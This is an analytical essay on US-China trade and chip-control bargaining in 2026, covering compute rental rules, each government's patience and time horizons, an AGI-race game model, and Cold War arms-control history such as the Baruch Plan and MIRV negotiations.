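Rented chips are the fastest-growing part of China's computing supply. In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimated that China had access to as much compute as 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them rented abroad. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Renting would then supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

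If the United States stopped all renting and smuggling, China would lose up to 3.4 million of the expected 8.8 million. That would leave 5.4 million, so China's compute would grow by less than a fifth instead of nearly doubling. The actual loss will be smaller because the rule exempts some uses, officials will grant some licences and smuggled chips already in China will stay there. Chinese companies may also be able to rent from data centres inside the United States, where, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, the bureau has few powers to restrict remote access. Moving there would let them keep their compute, but Washington could more easily watch them and later cut them off.

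Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute at the time. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 7% is close to that median in absolute terms, since 7% of 8.8 million is about 620,000 chips. The share is smaller mainly because the institute expects the rest of China's compute to grow so much.

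The rule's effect on the American lead in compute depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement, combined with the withdrawal of Washington's H200 licences, would increase the lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If we apply the Institute for Progress's percentages to Rhodium's sixfold figure, removing only the rented and smuggled share of China's compute would increase the lead to nearly 10 times. Rhodium expects the lead under strict enforcement to be between 5 and 17 times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself. The rule could therefore hurt China badly for a few years, but whether the damage lasts depends on the growth of Chinese production, as it does for the earlier controls.

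### Why China did not retaliate

China objected on 17 November. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. It is hard to tell whether the rule broke the truce. The American list of the Busan terms included a suspension of the affiliates rule but no promise to avoid new chip controls. China may have understood the agreement more broadly, or the presidents may have said more in private.

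Beijing could then easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of an export ban lapse. In December 2024 it had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. After Busan, it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so the ban could do real harm. But on 24 November, Beijing extended the suspension to 10 January. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, a quarter of the initial 200 that the White House said China had promised to buy.

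Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, explained that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and said China still had many options. This is plausible, but a spokesman for an impatient government would have reason to say the same. China had also given up very little by waiting, since on 24 November the rule was five days old and existing data centres still had 85 days to obtain licences.

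Uncertainty about enforcement is a better explanation for the timing. Suppose the United States is equally likely to enforce the rule strictly or loosely. Retaliation would do China 15 units of harm. It would bring relief worth 25 units under strict enforcement, but only 3 under loose enforcement because there is less to undo. If China retaliates at once, it loses 1 unit on average. If it waits and retaliates only against strict enforcement, it gains 5 on average, or 4.5 with a discount factor of 0.90 for the delay. Even with a discount factor of 0.50, waiting would be worth 2.5. Patient and impatient governments would both wait, so we can infer little from China's restraint about how patient it is.

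Beijing had good reason to doubt that Washington would enforce the rule strictly. The Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But on 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List. China still extended the minerals suspension the next day, so this one visible act of enforcement did not change its mind.

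Trump's remark also supports the idea that China was reluctant to use up a threat. If American officials delay enforcement because they fear retaliation, the threat is already working. Rhodium expects this fear to continue and thinks Washington will probably end up somewhere between strict enforcement and a deal. If Beijing had restored the minerals ban in November, American officials would have had less reason to hold back, and foreign buyers would have had another reason to finance gallium plants outside China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai told The Straits Times that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

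Still, the threat did not stop the United States from issuing the rule. Beijing also cannot put off carrying out the threat forever, because others will eventually stop believing it. The best reading of the evidence is that China did not yet know how much the rule would hurt, and that its threat was more useful for influencing enforcement than as a punishment. The licensing decisions due by February should help show which explanation is right. If US officials refuse most of the licences and Beijing responds quickly, it was probably waiting for information. If Beijing keeps extending its suspensions as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, patience or reluctance to use the threat becomes more likely.

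Some officials in Beijing may mind the rule less than the ministries' statements imply. The government has been blocking H200 imports to protect Huawei's market, and Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia also have less need for Huawei's. But Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace millions of rented ones by 2027, so protecting Huawei is unlikely to be the main reason for China's restraint.

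### What could change by 10 January

On 16 October, China proposed new controls of its own on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover installing restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the American rule, which targets remote use. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

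These controls would probably give Beijing much less leverage than its rare-earth restrictions, because American companies have strong models and the best-known Chinese ones are free to download. The controls may matter more for keeping Chinese methods in China. They would also give Beijing another measure it could offer to suspend.

The United States may soon add tariffs under Section 301, a trade law that allows them after an investigation into unfair foreign practices. American courts struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and the administration plans to replace them with the new ones. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, expects an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity to finish by the end of 2026, The Straits Times reports. Unnamed people familiar with the plan said the new tariffs would not raise the overall rate above the level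 agreed with China.

If so, Chinese exporters would pay about what they expected to pay under the truce. But tariffs with a firmer legal basis would make later American threats more credible, because importers would have less hope that a court would cancel the tariffs. When China extended its tariff suspension in November, its tariff commission said it had noted the American plan and would adjust its countermeasures "in light of developments". So the two governments could disagree in January about whether a replacement tariff is a new one.

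Trump and Xi can discuss the truce and the chip rule at the G20 summit in December, but the truce expires less than four weeks later, which would leave them little time to settle a large deal. Another short extension looks more likely, since both governments have chosen one before and neither has yet seen how the chip rule will work.

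## How long each government can afford to wait

Patience is a source of bargaining power, so China should get the better terms if, as commentators often say, it is the side that can wait. Xi can expect to stay in office longer than Trump. But both governments retreated within weeks when the confrontation of 2025 became expensive, and China has lost little by waiting since then.

### Trump's last two years

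Trump's party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that the Democrats had won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats. Voters were worried about high costs after the war with Iran and Trump's tariffs, according to PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job'* (2026).

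The new Congress meets on 3 January, a week before the truce expires. AsiaOne's *Trump's political humbling signals short-term gain, long-term pain for China* (2026) points out that Congress may press Trump to release the arms package for Taiwan and look harder at Chinese investments. But Trump can veto its bills, and the Democrats would need about 35 Republican votes in the House and as many as 13 in the Senate to override a veto. He will still make most decisions on tariffs and export licences.

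Analysts disagree about how the defeat will affect Trump's approach to China. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's Foreign Ministry, told AsiaOne that Trump could be even less willing to upset relations with China. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned in *Where China sees the danger in a wounded Trump* (Feng, 2026) that a president with less room at home might act more boldly abroad, for instance by putting new pressure on Chinese companies. The new chip rule came 13 days after the election, which fits Singleton's view, although officials had probably started drafting it much earlier.

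Trump also has one less reason to hurry now that the election is over. A trade fight in September would have raised prices just before the vote, but the next national election is not until November 2028, so he can probably tolerate a few months of higher prices more easily now.

Trump's term, however, ends on 20 January 2029. Suppose a deal brings a leader one unit of political benefit for each month it is in force during his term. With 25 months left, Trump loses 4% of the total benefit if the deal is delayed by a month, and this would rise to 8% with 12 months left. If Xi stays until the autumn of 2032, he has about 70 months left and loses only 1.4%. Using 4% and 1.4% as discount rates in the earlier formula would give Xi almost three-quarters of the gains. This exaggerates Xi's advantage, because presidents also care about their party and their reputation after they leave, but a fixed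 term tends to make a leader less patient as it runs out.

Trump also reacts to financial markets. After he announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 12% in four trading days. Interest rates on US government debt then rose sharply. On 9 April he suspended the higher tariffs on most countries for 90 days. In October 2025 the index fell 2.7% on the day he threatened China with an extra 100% tariff, and two days later he wrote that everything with China would be fine.

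But shortages were probably a stronger reason than share prices for his largest concession to China. On 9 April he raised the tariff on Chinese goods while suspending the others, and he cut it only after the Geneva talks in May. By then the S&P 500 had recovered almost all of its April losses, though partly because investors expected a cut. Retailers had warned him of empty shelves, and carmakers were running short of magnets.

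### Xi's year before the party congress

The Chinese Communist Party holds its next congress in autumn 2027, when most observers expect Xi to win a fourth five-year term as leader. He is preparing for it during a purge that has removed dozens of senior figures from the party and the armed forces. Feng reports that a recent meeting of the Central Committee, the party's senior body of a few hundred officials, had its lowest attendance in over half a century. On 24 November, the day Beijing extended its minerals suspension, the authorities opened an investigation into a member of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. It was the fourth such case since the last congress, according to The Straits Times.

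Xi therefore has good reason to avoid a crisis with Washington in 2027. *China has a lot riding on Trump's GOP in the midterms* (Feng 2026) argues that calmer relations have given him room to steady the economy and purge the military. A collapse of the truce would hurt him more before the party congress than after it. But he loses little if talks on a permanent deal drag on, and he may prefer to postpone any concession that rivals could call weak.

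China's weak economy gives its government a further reason to keep the truce. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *China's Truce with Trump Buys It Valuable Time* (2026), described a housing crash that had wiped out the savings of tens of millions of families and left local governments short of money. Chinese households account for about 40% of spending in the economy, compared with more than two-thirds in the United States, and consumer prices barely rose in 2024 or 2025. Because domestic demand is so weak, factories that lose American customers struggle to replace them at home.

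In April 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that 10 to 20 million people in China worked on goods bound for the United States, or roughly 1.4 to 2.7% of the country's workers. Far fewer people lost their jobs, partly because exporters found customers elsewhere. Still, an official survey of manufacturers that month showed export orders at their lowest since 2022 and factories cutting staff. Xi has to worry about unemployment in the coastal provinces that make most of China's exports, even though he does not face voters.

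### Is China the patient side?

The usual argument is that the two leaders are on "vastly different clocks", a New York Times phrase quoted in Political Wire's *China's Leader Xi Seeks to Extend Truce with Trump* (2026). Trump had an election and a war to deal with, while Xi answers to no electorate and could prolong the truce on his own terms. Xi has encouraged this view, telling senior officials in January 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side.

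Xi's remark is weaker evidence of patience than it looks. He meant it partly to raise morale, and it expresses a belief that China will be stronger later. Even an impatient government would wait if it expected much better terms next year. If that belief proved wrong, an impatient government might settle quickly.

China has already tried waiting for a new American president, with poor results. Under a deal signed in January 2020, it promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods over two years. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that it had bought none of that extra amount. Feng recalls that Beijing expected Joe Biden to undo Trump's hard-line policies. Biden kept the tariffs and added the chip controls. Waiting saved China the cost of the purchases, but its bargaining position got worse.

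Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told AsiaOne that the next president might be very different from Trump and that "two more years of stability" would already be good for China. He wants the time to prepare for a possible showdown over Taiwan or another trade war. Such preparation would improve China's outside option, so it would be worth waiting for even if Beijing discounted the future quite heavily. But if Beijing expects a tougher successor, it also faces a deadline, because any lasting concession it wants from Trump has to come before January 2029.

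The record of reversals does not clearly favour either side. In 2025 Washington withdrew its harshest new measures within about three months, and Beijing cut its highest tariff and suspended its October rare-earth controls even sooner. But Beijing has kept its April 2025 licence requirements for twenty months, and Washington has kept controls on the best chips for four years. Both governments tend to keep measures that do them little harm until the harm grows, and then drop them.

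Xi has also reversed himself at home. He defended strict Covid lockdowns for almost three years, longer than most elected governments would have. He then abruptly abandoned most of them in December 2022, within weeks of street protests and while the economy was suffering.

### What studies of time horizons can settle

*Over the Horizon* (2017), by the political scientist David Edelstein, makes the fullest case that patience shapes relations between great powers. Edelstein argues that established powers often cooperate with rising ones that may later threaten them because their leaders are unsure what a rising power will eventually want. They therefore put off confronting it and take the gains available now. A patient rising power, in turn, has reason to avoid provoking them until it is stronger.

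One of his cases is Europe in the 1920s. He explained on the blog Page 99 Test (2017) that Britain was too absorbed in its immediate economic problems to deal with the long-term threat from Germany. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, put off pressing his country's claims, and the two countries cooperated more than anyone had expected.

In Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein said that Trump had very short time horizons and wanted results that would benefit him immediately. He also gave arms sales as an example of a short-term gain with long-term consequences. Allowing H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the price is a similar trade.

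But Edelstein admitted he could not say whether time horizons belong to states or to their leaders. If they belong to leaders, American patience could change in January 2029. The Modern War Institute's review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, makes the more damaging criticism that the book never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a separate measure, we might infer Trump's impatience from his deals and then use it to explain those same deals.

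In *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012), Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport questioned whether leaders have a stable discount rate. They drew on experiments showing that people think about distant events in general terms, mainly whether they are desirable, and about near ones in practical detail. A government might therefore seem very patient about Taiwan's status in 2049 and quite impatient about next month's magnet shipments. It might also welcome an agreement several years away, then balk as the date approaches and it starts to consider the practical difficulties.

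### How patient Americans and Chinese people are

Economists have measured patience directly, but in individuals. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2012 survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, including 2,574 in China and 1,072 in the United States. Interviewers asked people to choose between a hypothetical payment today and a larger one in a year, assuming no inflation. In the German version, the first choice was between €100 now and €154 later. People who took the €100 were then offered €185 for waiting, and people who chose to wait were offered €125. After five such questions, the researchers knew roughly how much extra money each person required to wait a year. These answers made up 71% of the patience score. The rest came from asking people how willing they were to give something up now to benefit more later.

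Americans scored 0.81 for patience, the third highest of the 76 countries, according to Science Focus' *Top 10*. A score of 0 is the world average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. China was not in the top ten, so it scored no higher than the United Kingdom, which came tenth with 0.54. The 13 countries in South and East Asia averaged 0.

Even so, differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in patience between individuals. Assuming individual scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would be more patient than a randomly chosen Chinese person about 58% of the time if China's average was 0.54, and about 73% of the time if it was 0.

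The idea that Chinese people are especially patient may owe something to an older measure of "long-term orientation" by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Falk and colleagues note that Hofstede's measure makes Asian countries look considerably more patient than their own survey does. His measure includes questions about national pride and doing favours for friends, and his respondents were mostly IBM employees, so Falk's survey is the better measure of willingness to wait for money.

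We can learn little about governments from either measure. Someone who is indifferent between €100 now and €154 in a year has an annual discount factor of 0.65, which would be far too low for a state that can borrow at a few percent. The person may need the money for rent or doubt that the later payment will come. The leaders who negotiate can also be more or less patient than their citizens. An American president may have to act before an election even if voters are patient with their own savings, and Xi can ignore impatient citizens unless they threaten his rule.

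### What a concession tells the other side

Governments reveal more through what they accept, but the same concession can have several causes. Suppose a government can have 40 now or hold out for a year and expect 44. With a discount factor of 0.95, the 44 is worth 41.8 today, so it holds out. Three different changes would each make it accept the 40:

- It is less patient. With a discount factor of 0.85, the later 44 is worth only 37.4.
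- Delay costs it more. If holding out costs 3 over the year, waiting is worth 38.8.
- Its alternative gets worse. If it can then expect only 41 next year, waiting is worth about 39.

An opponent that sees only the concession cannot tell which of these happened. It could find out by observing whether the government still concedes once a truce has stopped the losses from delay, and whether the government would choose 40 now or 44 in a year if the opponent guaranteed either, with no losses in between.

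| Why it accepted 40 | Under a truce that stops the losses | Offered 40 now or a guaranteed 44 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Still concedes | Takes the 40 |
| Higher cost of delay | Holds out | Waits for the 44 |
| Worse alternative | Still concedes | Waits for the 44 |

The Busan truce comes fairly close to the first test. Both governments made large concessions in 2025 while tariffs and shortages were hurting them. The truce relieved most of that pressure, and since then they have mainly traded smaller favours and postponed the "bigger deal" that Bessent mentioned. The serious harm from delay therefore seems the best explanation for both sides' concessions in 2025. Trump's approval of H200 sales came after the truce and fits this explanation less well, although his administration saw the sales as good for American companies in their own right.

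The second test is to compare when each side wants its benefits. Trump has asked for aircraft orders, a share of chip revenue, and farm purchases through 2028. The farm pledges end about three weeks before he leaves office. China's requests include a permanent end to arms sales to Taiwan, which would be worth most to it over decades. This is the best evidence that Beijing is more patient in the strict sense, but it isn't conclusive. American negotiators may doubt that China would honour a longer purchase agreement, and Beijing may be asking for something permanent only as an opening demand.

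A cleaner test of impatience would be for China to offer Trump a choice between large purchases in 2027 and much larger ones after 2029, with some guarantee of delivery. Washington could similarly offer Xi a small tariff cut before the congress or a bigger one afterwards. Each side could also watch how the other reacts when delay becomes more or less harmful to it. If American companies built up a year's stock of magnets and Washington immediately became more stubborn, that would mean its earlier concessions had more to do with shortages than with impatience.

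### If decisive AI is close

A government's expectations about AI could matter more than its election calendar. Suppose two governments both discount the future at 5% a year, but only one thinks there is a 30% chance each year that someone will build AI so powerful that today's trade terms no longer matter. That government's effective discount rate is about 35%, and under the earlier formula its share of the gains would fall from a half to an eighth. It would want benefits quickly and care little about promises for 2030.

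A government that believes decisive AI is close would care far more about who has the chips in the next two years. We would expect it to be flexible on soybeans and tariffs but stubborn on compute. Washington behaved roughly like this in November 2026, when it kept the truce and tightened the chip rules. Selling H200s a year earlier was harder to reconcile with that belief. Beijing's refusal to let in most of those H200s suggests that it does not expect the next two years to be decisive, since it is giving up compute now to have a stronger chip industry later.

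American officials have disagreed in public about how soon extraordinarily capable AI will arrive. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI, told The New York Times in March 2025 that it would probably arrive during Trump's presidency. That August David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. AI has advanced a great deal since, and the Commerce Department used the phrase "American Super Intelligence Technology" when it announced the November 2026 rule. This suggests that officials now take the prospect of such systems more seriously, though the phrase may be only marketing.

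Chinese officials have talked more about putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035. A government that expected one breakthrough to decide the US-China competition by 2028 would probably not plan this way. But public plans are also meant to guide local officials and companies, so they may not reflect what Xi privately expects.

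If both governments came to expect decisive AI soon, they might find restraint harder. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. In every round, each country either proceeds carefully or rushes. Rushing makes a country more likely to build AGI first, but an AGI built in a rush harms both countries. Until AGI arrives, the countries also earn ordinary returns from their AI.

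Suppose that being first is worth 100 more than being second, and that rushing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Rushing then has an expected gain of 20, or 10 after subtracting a shared loss of 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development must bring about 1.1 more in ordinary returns per round to make rushing unattractive. If the chance is 50%, it must bring 10 more, because the countries expect fewer rounds in which to earn those returns.

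The result reverses if both governments think a rushed AGI would be dangerous enough. If the shared harm is 25, rushing brings a net loss of 5. Each country will then proceed carefully as long as the other does, even if rushing brings slightly higher ordinary returns in the meantime. With a 50% chance of AGI in each round, neither country is tempted to rush unless those extra returns exceed 5. With a 10% chance, the limit is about 0.6. Believing that AGI is close thus makes mutual restraint easier to sustain if the governments fear it, but harder if they mainly want to be first.

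## Cold War arms control: why rivals held out and what waiting cost

Two patient governments can take longer to reach an agreement than two impatient ones. Fearon (1998) explained why and applied the argument to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union held out for better terms while both paid for more weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put more of the blame on inspections, which may reassure one side only by exposing the other's secrets. Satellites later eased this problem by letting each country check limits that it could not have checked in the 1950s. But delay also made a new kind of missile harder to ban, because once it had been tested, a ban would have required inspectors.

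### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

In the 1980s many political scientists treated arms control as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they play repeatedly, each can deter the other by threatening to retaliate. The threat works better the more they value the future, so patience seemed to help cooperation.

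Fearon objected that governments have to choose a treaty before they can enforce it, and that they usually disagree about which one. His model therefore has two phases. First, each side holds out for the treaty it prefers until one of them gives way. Then they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed terms, and if either catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good.

Suppose two countries are negotiating an agreement that has only two possible versions. Each version gives one country 6 a year and the other 4 for as long as it lasts, and the versions differ in which country gets 6. Neither country gets anything until they agree. A country that cheats gets 12 a year until the other finds out, and nothing after that.

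The country with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. If it receives 4 a year and discounts the future at 5% a year, honouring the agreement for ever is worth 4/0.05, or 80. Cheating is worth more than that only if it goes undetected for over eight years. At a discount rate of 20%, honouring the agreement is worth only 20, and about two years of undetected cheating would be enough. Patient governments can therefore rely on slower or poorer verification. A fairer split also reduces the incentive to cheat. If each side received 5 a year, then at a 5% discount rate cheating would have to go undetected for almost eleven years to be worthwhile.

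### Why patience prolongs the bargaining

The first phase is a war of attrition, like the contest between stubborn bargainers described earlier. The expected delay follows in four steps, with r as the annual discount rate:

1. The side that holds out longer gets 6 a year instead of 4. The extra 2 a year for ever is worth 2/r today.
2. Holding out costs a side 4 a year, because it could have that much by giving way now.
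3. Let h be the rate at which the other side gives way. Holding out then brings an expected gain of h × 2/r a year. If this were more than 4, a government would never give way, and if it were less, it would give way at once. A contest in which either side might give way at any time therefore requires h × 2/r = 4, so h = 2r.
4. Both sides give way at this rate, so the contest ends at a combined rate of 4r. The average delay is 1/(4r).

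At a discount rate of 5%, each side concedes at a rate of 10% a year, and agreement takes five years on average. At a discount rate of 20%, agreement takes 15 months on average.

| Annual discount rate | Average delay before agreement | How long cheating must go undetected to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | 8.1 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 20% | 1.25 years | 2 years |

Patience makes an agreement easier to keep, but it also makes governments take longer to reach one, because a patient government values the better terms it could get by holding out more highly and minds the wait less.

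The governments waste a fifth of the agreement's value, as they measure it, at any of these discount rates. But the danger to everyone else depends on how long the delay lasts, whatever the discount rate. If each year without an agreement carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, the total risk is about 5% over five years and just over 1% over a year and a quarter.

The delay also depends on how bad the stalemate is. If each side loses another 6 a year to an arms race, the average delay at the 5% rate falls from five years to two. If each side instead gains 2 a year from a truce during the talks, the average delay rises to ten years. A truce like the one agreed in Busan, though meant to help the talks, could therefore prolong them.

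In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, patience affects each side's share but causes no delay, because the bargainers can propose any split. In the example here, both countries would prefer 5 each to a contest worth no more than the equivalent of 4 a year to either, but Fearon's model rules out that compromise. Fearon admits that this is probably his most restrictive assumption. He defends it by arguing that a leader may need the consent of ministries and interest groups for each new offer, so waiting for the other side to move can be easier than drafting a compromise.

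Delay can also arise when any split is possible, if each side has private information. But theorists have found that making delay less harmful to the two sides prolongs talks in some equilibria and leads to almost immediate agreement in others. Even in Fearon's model, one side may give way at the start. His argument is therefore best read as explaining why patient rivals sometimes deadlock, and it cannot be used to predict how long a given negotiation will last.

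The evidence for this theory is also rough, because nobody can measure a leader's discount rate well. Fearon instead compared agreements by how long governments expected them to last. Border disputes, where a settlement may hold for generations, often last for decades, while finance ministries quickly agree on joint action to steady a currency. This fits the theory, but territorial disputes also arouse nationalism, which could explain much of the difference.

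### The Baruch Plan and the 1950s

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the controls afterwards. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

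The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while only the United States had the bomb, and Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. A compromise may have been impossible, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and probably would not have stopped it.

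Waiting made such a deal harder. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, which ended the monopoly that Washington had been offering to give up. Verification also became harder. In 1946 the United States held almost all the world's bomb material and knew where it was, but by the mid-1950s both countries had made so much that inspectors could no longer have been sure of finding a hidden stock.

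By 1955 some American leaders saw delay as an advantage. In a June memo that Fearon quotes, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production forever, and that this gave Washington bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. In Fearon's terms, Dulles was holding out because he expected the Soviets to give way first.

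Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose research Fearon draws on, concluded instead from the same record that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement Moscow might accept. If he is right, no deal existed that both sides wanted, so they were not really bargaining over terms. Dulles's memo supports Fearon, because in it Dulles treated the arms race as a burden worth bearing for a better settlement, but the military may have wanted something else.

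Dulles was right that the Soviet economy would struggle, but it took another thirty years for Moscow to make large concessions. Coe and Vaynman cite an estimate that the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on its nuclear weapons programme during the Cold War. Even a favourable outcome may not justify such a long and expensive wait, especially when a crisis could have ended in nuclear war at any point.

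### The test ban and the satellites

By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. They also disagreed about what the inspectors could do. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that inspectors would spy as surely as a mouse in a room would go for the cheese.

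The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban within weeks once they left out underground tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each country could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory. If one side resumed testing, the other could do the same. But both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

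The limited ban fits Fearon's prediction that governments bargain seriously only over limits they expect to be able to enforce. The historical record is therefore misleading about cheating. It rarely seems to be the main problem in the negotiations historians study, partly because governments never seriously attempt agreements they expect it to undermine.

Nuclear missiles were harder to limit. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a freeze on both countries' missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check it. Moscow refused, and American officials privately worried that Soviet inspectors would learn too much about American warheads. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the SALT I agreement, which relied on satellites instead of inspectors. It limited silos and submarine launchers because satellites could count those but not the missiles themselves.

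Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. This is probably only part of the explanation, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, four years before Moscow refused the freeze. The photographs improved and officials came to trust them more, but the military balance also changed. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, notes that the freeze would have preserved the American lead, and that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up.

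The Soviet Union got better terms by waiting. In 1967 the United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by the middle of the next year. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 and the United States 1,054. American negotiators could accept fewer launchers partly because the agreement was to last only five years, and partly because the United States had a new technology that it did not restrict. The delay also made limits easier to check.

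### How flight tests closed off a ban

That technology was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fired everything could destroy only 500 silos. With three warheads on each, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 missiles left. MIRVs therefore made it more tempting to strike first in a crisis.

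A ban on flight tests could have stopped MIRVs without inspectors. Armed forces need many test flights before they trust a weapon this complicated, and the other side could watch those flights with radar and satellites. Once the tests were complete, only an inspector with access to a missile could tell whether it carried one warhead or several. A ban that each side could check from outside therefore had to come before either had tested enough to rely on the weapon.

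The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Four days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson had to call off upcoming arms talks. Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, but his administration did not open exploratory talks until November. Kieninger reports that by June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles since August 1968 and planned another 21 over the next year.

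Fearon's model has no such deadline, but we can add one to the example. Suppose the two countries can agree on a verifiable ban only within the next two years. If they bargain as they would without a deadline, their chance of settling in time is about 33% with a discount rate of 5%, and about 80% with a rate of 20%. Governments that saw the deadline coming would have reason to hurry, but one that hoped to have the weapon could let the deadline pass.

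When the negotiators did discuss MIRVs, in 1970, each side made an offer that suited its own position.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | No ban |
| Production | No ban | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| Inspectors on site | Yes | No |

The United States had already tested MIRVs, so the American offer would have let it stockpile them while keeping the Soviet Union from developing them. The Soviet offer would have let Moscow catch up in testing, and nobody could have verified the offer's other terms from outside.

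A presidential advisory committee suggested combining the two offers by adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal, according to a document in the National Security Archive, a Washington collection of declassified records. The committee believed the United States could monitor such a ban adequately, and pointed out that Washington had never offered one without also demanding inspectors. The American delegation separately asked for permission to add a production ban to its own offer. The White House refused, a member of the delegation told the Boston broadcaster WGBH.

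The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles. Each country's arsenal eventually passed 10,000 warheads. In December 1974, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970.

### Whether Moscow would have agreed

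Historians and former officials still disagree about whether the two governments could have agreed on a ban. In *Salt I* (1978), Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the American delegation, called the lack of a ban the main failure of the talks and wrote that one had still been possible at the time. The delegation member who spoke to WGBH said that senior Soviet officials had told him their government would have accepted a test ban, knowing that only the United States had tested the weapon.

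Kissinger gave a different account in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban, and that MIRVs were the only funded programme with which Washington could answer the rapid Soviet build-up. Soviet behaviour gives his account some support. In December 1970, Moscow proposed an agreement on missile defences alone, which would have left it free to keep modernising its missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

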